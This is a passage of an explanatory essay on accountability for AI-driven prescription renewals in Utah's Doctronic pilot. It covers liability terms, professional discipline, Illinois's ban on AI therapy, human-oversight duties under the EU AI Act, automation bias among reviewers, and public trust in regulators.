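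### Liability

A patient injured by a careless doctor can sue for malpractice, and the doctor's insurer usually pays. The Utah agreement preserves patients' right to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, but does not require the company to carry insurance. The company says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, and describes the policy as the first of its kind. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether a company in this position is responsible for mistakes as a doctor would be. Courts have not settled this, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

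The state had protected patients' right to sue, but Doctronic asked them to give most of it up in its terms of service. State officials reviewing the terms found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a limit on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A night in hospital with internal bleeding costs far more than $200. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

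A court might not have enforced such terms, but they could still discourage an injured patient from calling a lawyer. They are also hard to reconcile with the company's claim to be insured like a doctor, because the insurance protects patients only if the company can be held liable.

### Professional duty and complaints

Doctors have a personal duty to their patients, and a board can discipline them for unprofessional conduct. The pilot replaces some of this accountability with rules for the company. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, which removes two of the conflicts of interest that affect general chatbots. However, no individual has a doctor's duty for each decision. A renewal still names a doctor as the prescriber, but the state has agreed not to discipline doctors who only let their name be used.

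This is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise take the blame for a decision he never saw. But his name on the bottle could mislead the patient into thinking he had made the decision. It would be more honest to print the company's name and hold the company to a doctor's standard of care.

The agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients, before discussing a renewal, that they are talking to AI and how to complain to the state. The company must also report any harm it learns of. But as with advice from health chatbots, patients may never connect harm that develops slowly with the AI's decision, so the company may not hear about it.

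A patient who does make the connection might still struggle to prove her case. The agreement exempts the AI from a rule that requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must log the system's decisions for review, but that log is less useful to a patient than a record she can ask for. The state could fix this cheaply by giving every patient a copy of the conversation and the reasons for the decision.

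### Two states, two answers

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach to therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

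The best argument for Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy is that therapy has few of the safeguards that make Utah's pilot tolerable. A renewal continues a treatment that a doctor chose, and a pharmacist sees it before the patient takes a pill. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a harmful reply reaches the client immediately. Experts can usually agree on whether a dose is safe, but they often disagree about what a therapist should have said. A person in despair may also struggle to notice bad advice or complain about it, whereas a human therapist who sees danger can call for help.

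The law's main weakness is that it covers only services offered as therapy. A depressed person can still talk to a general chatbot, with no therapist involved and no state office collecting reports. A ban also produces little evidence about whether a supervised service could help people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

Utah's best argument is that the AI often replaces something worse than a careful doctor's review. The office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also notes that covering doctors often approve refills with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, based on their own records. The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, but for some patients the alternative is running out of pills.

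The number of people this would help is much less certain. The memo cites estimates that link 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths. But his 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a renewal doesn't lower the price. Others stop because of side effects or forget to take their medicine.

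The memo also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with emergency refills. A patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and the AI has mainly a record of which drugs she has collected. The office still recommended encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their medical records or take a free video appointment. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. This is defensible for a patient on an allergy tablet, but less so for one on a blood thinner, whose medical record might show a recent bleed.

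Both states' choices can be right because the tasks differ so much. But Utah's sandbox also covers a youth therapy program being tested in some schools, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The arguments for automatic refills provide little support for the therapy program.

### What a human reviewer adds

Many people's answer to these problems is to keep a human in charge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

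These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 describes a good overseer well but does not specify how long she should have for each case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that over two months, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, the doctors had the authority to disagree with the software but did not have enough time to find a reason to.

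Suppose an AI makes 100 harmful mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A doctor who reads each case properly might catch 80 of them, leaving 20 patients at risk. A doctor who only glances at the screen might catch 10, leaving 90 at risk. Both can truthfully say that a doctor approved every renewal.

The hurried doctor may then take the blame for all 90. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and people are bad at watching a machine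 that rarely needs intervention.

Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with the AI in about 15% of cases, so they do seem to object when they see a reason. This is better evidence of real oversight than a rule that a doctor must approve each renewal. The rate could fall as reviewers get used to the system. Utah could test for this by slipping in a few unsafe renewals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

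Reviewers' jobs will also change if AI lets doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today, as the company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes. That would save money only if doctors spent much less time on each patient, so a company can't get the full savings of automation and still give patients the full protection of a doctor's attention. Patients should know how much of that attention they are getting.

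### Whether people trust the institutions

The institutional account has a problem when people doubt the institutions. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. A state that wants to reassure patients by supervising a company therefore starts at a disadvantage. The question was about the federal government, though, and people in Utah may think better of their state's regulators.

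People can want AI regulated but have little confidence in the present regulator because they expect it to be slow, ignorant or too friendly with the industry. In Gillespie and colleagues' global survey, 70% of people thought AI needed regulating.

Utah has given critics some reason for the last of these suspicions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the office's three objectives as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. The agreement with Doctronic stated that it was not an endorsement, but the state then announced a "groundbreaking partnership". Officials told the medical board that they had no interest in any company's finances, and there is no evidence that they did. Still, the office might find it awkward to call an experiment a failure after publicly launching it.

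An independent check would help with this, and Utah has moved in that direction. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions written by AI for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-check at least 10% each month. This time, the company met the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The case for such a reviewer is much stronger for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed than for acne cream.
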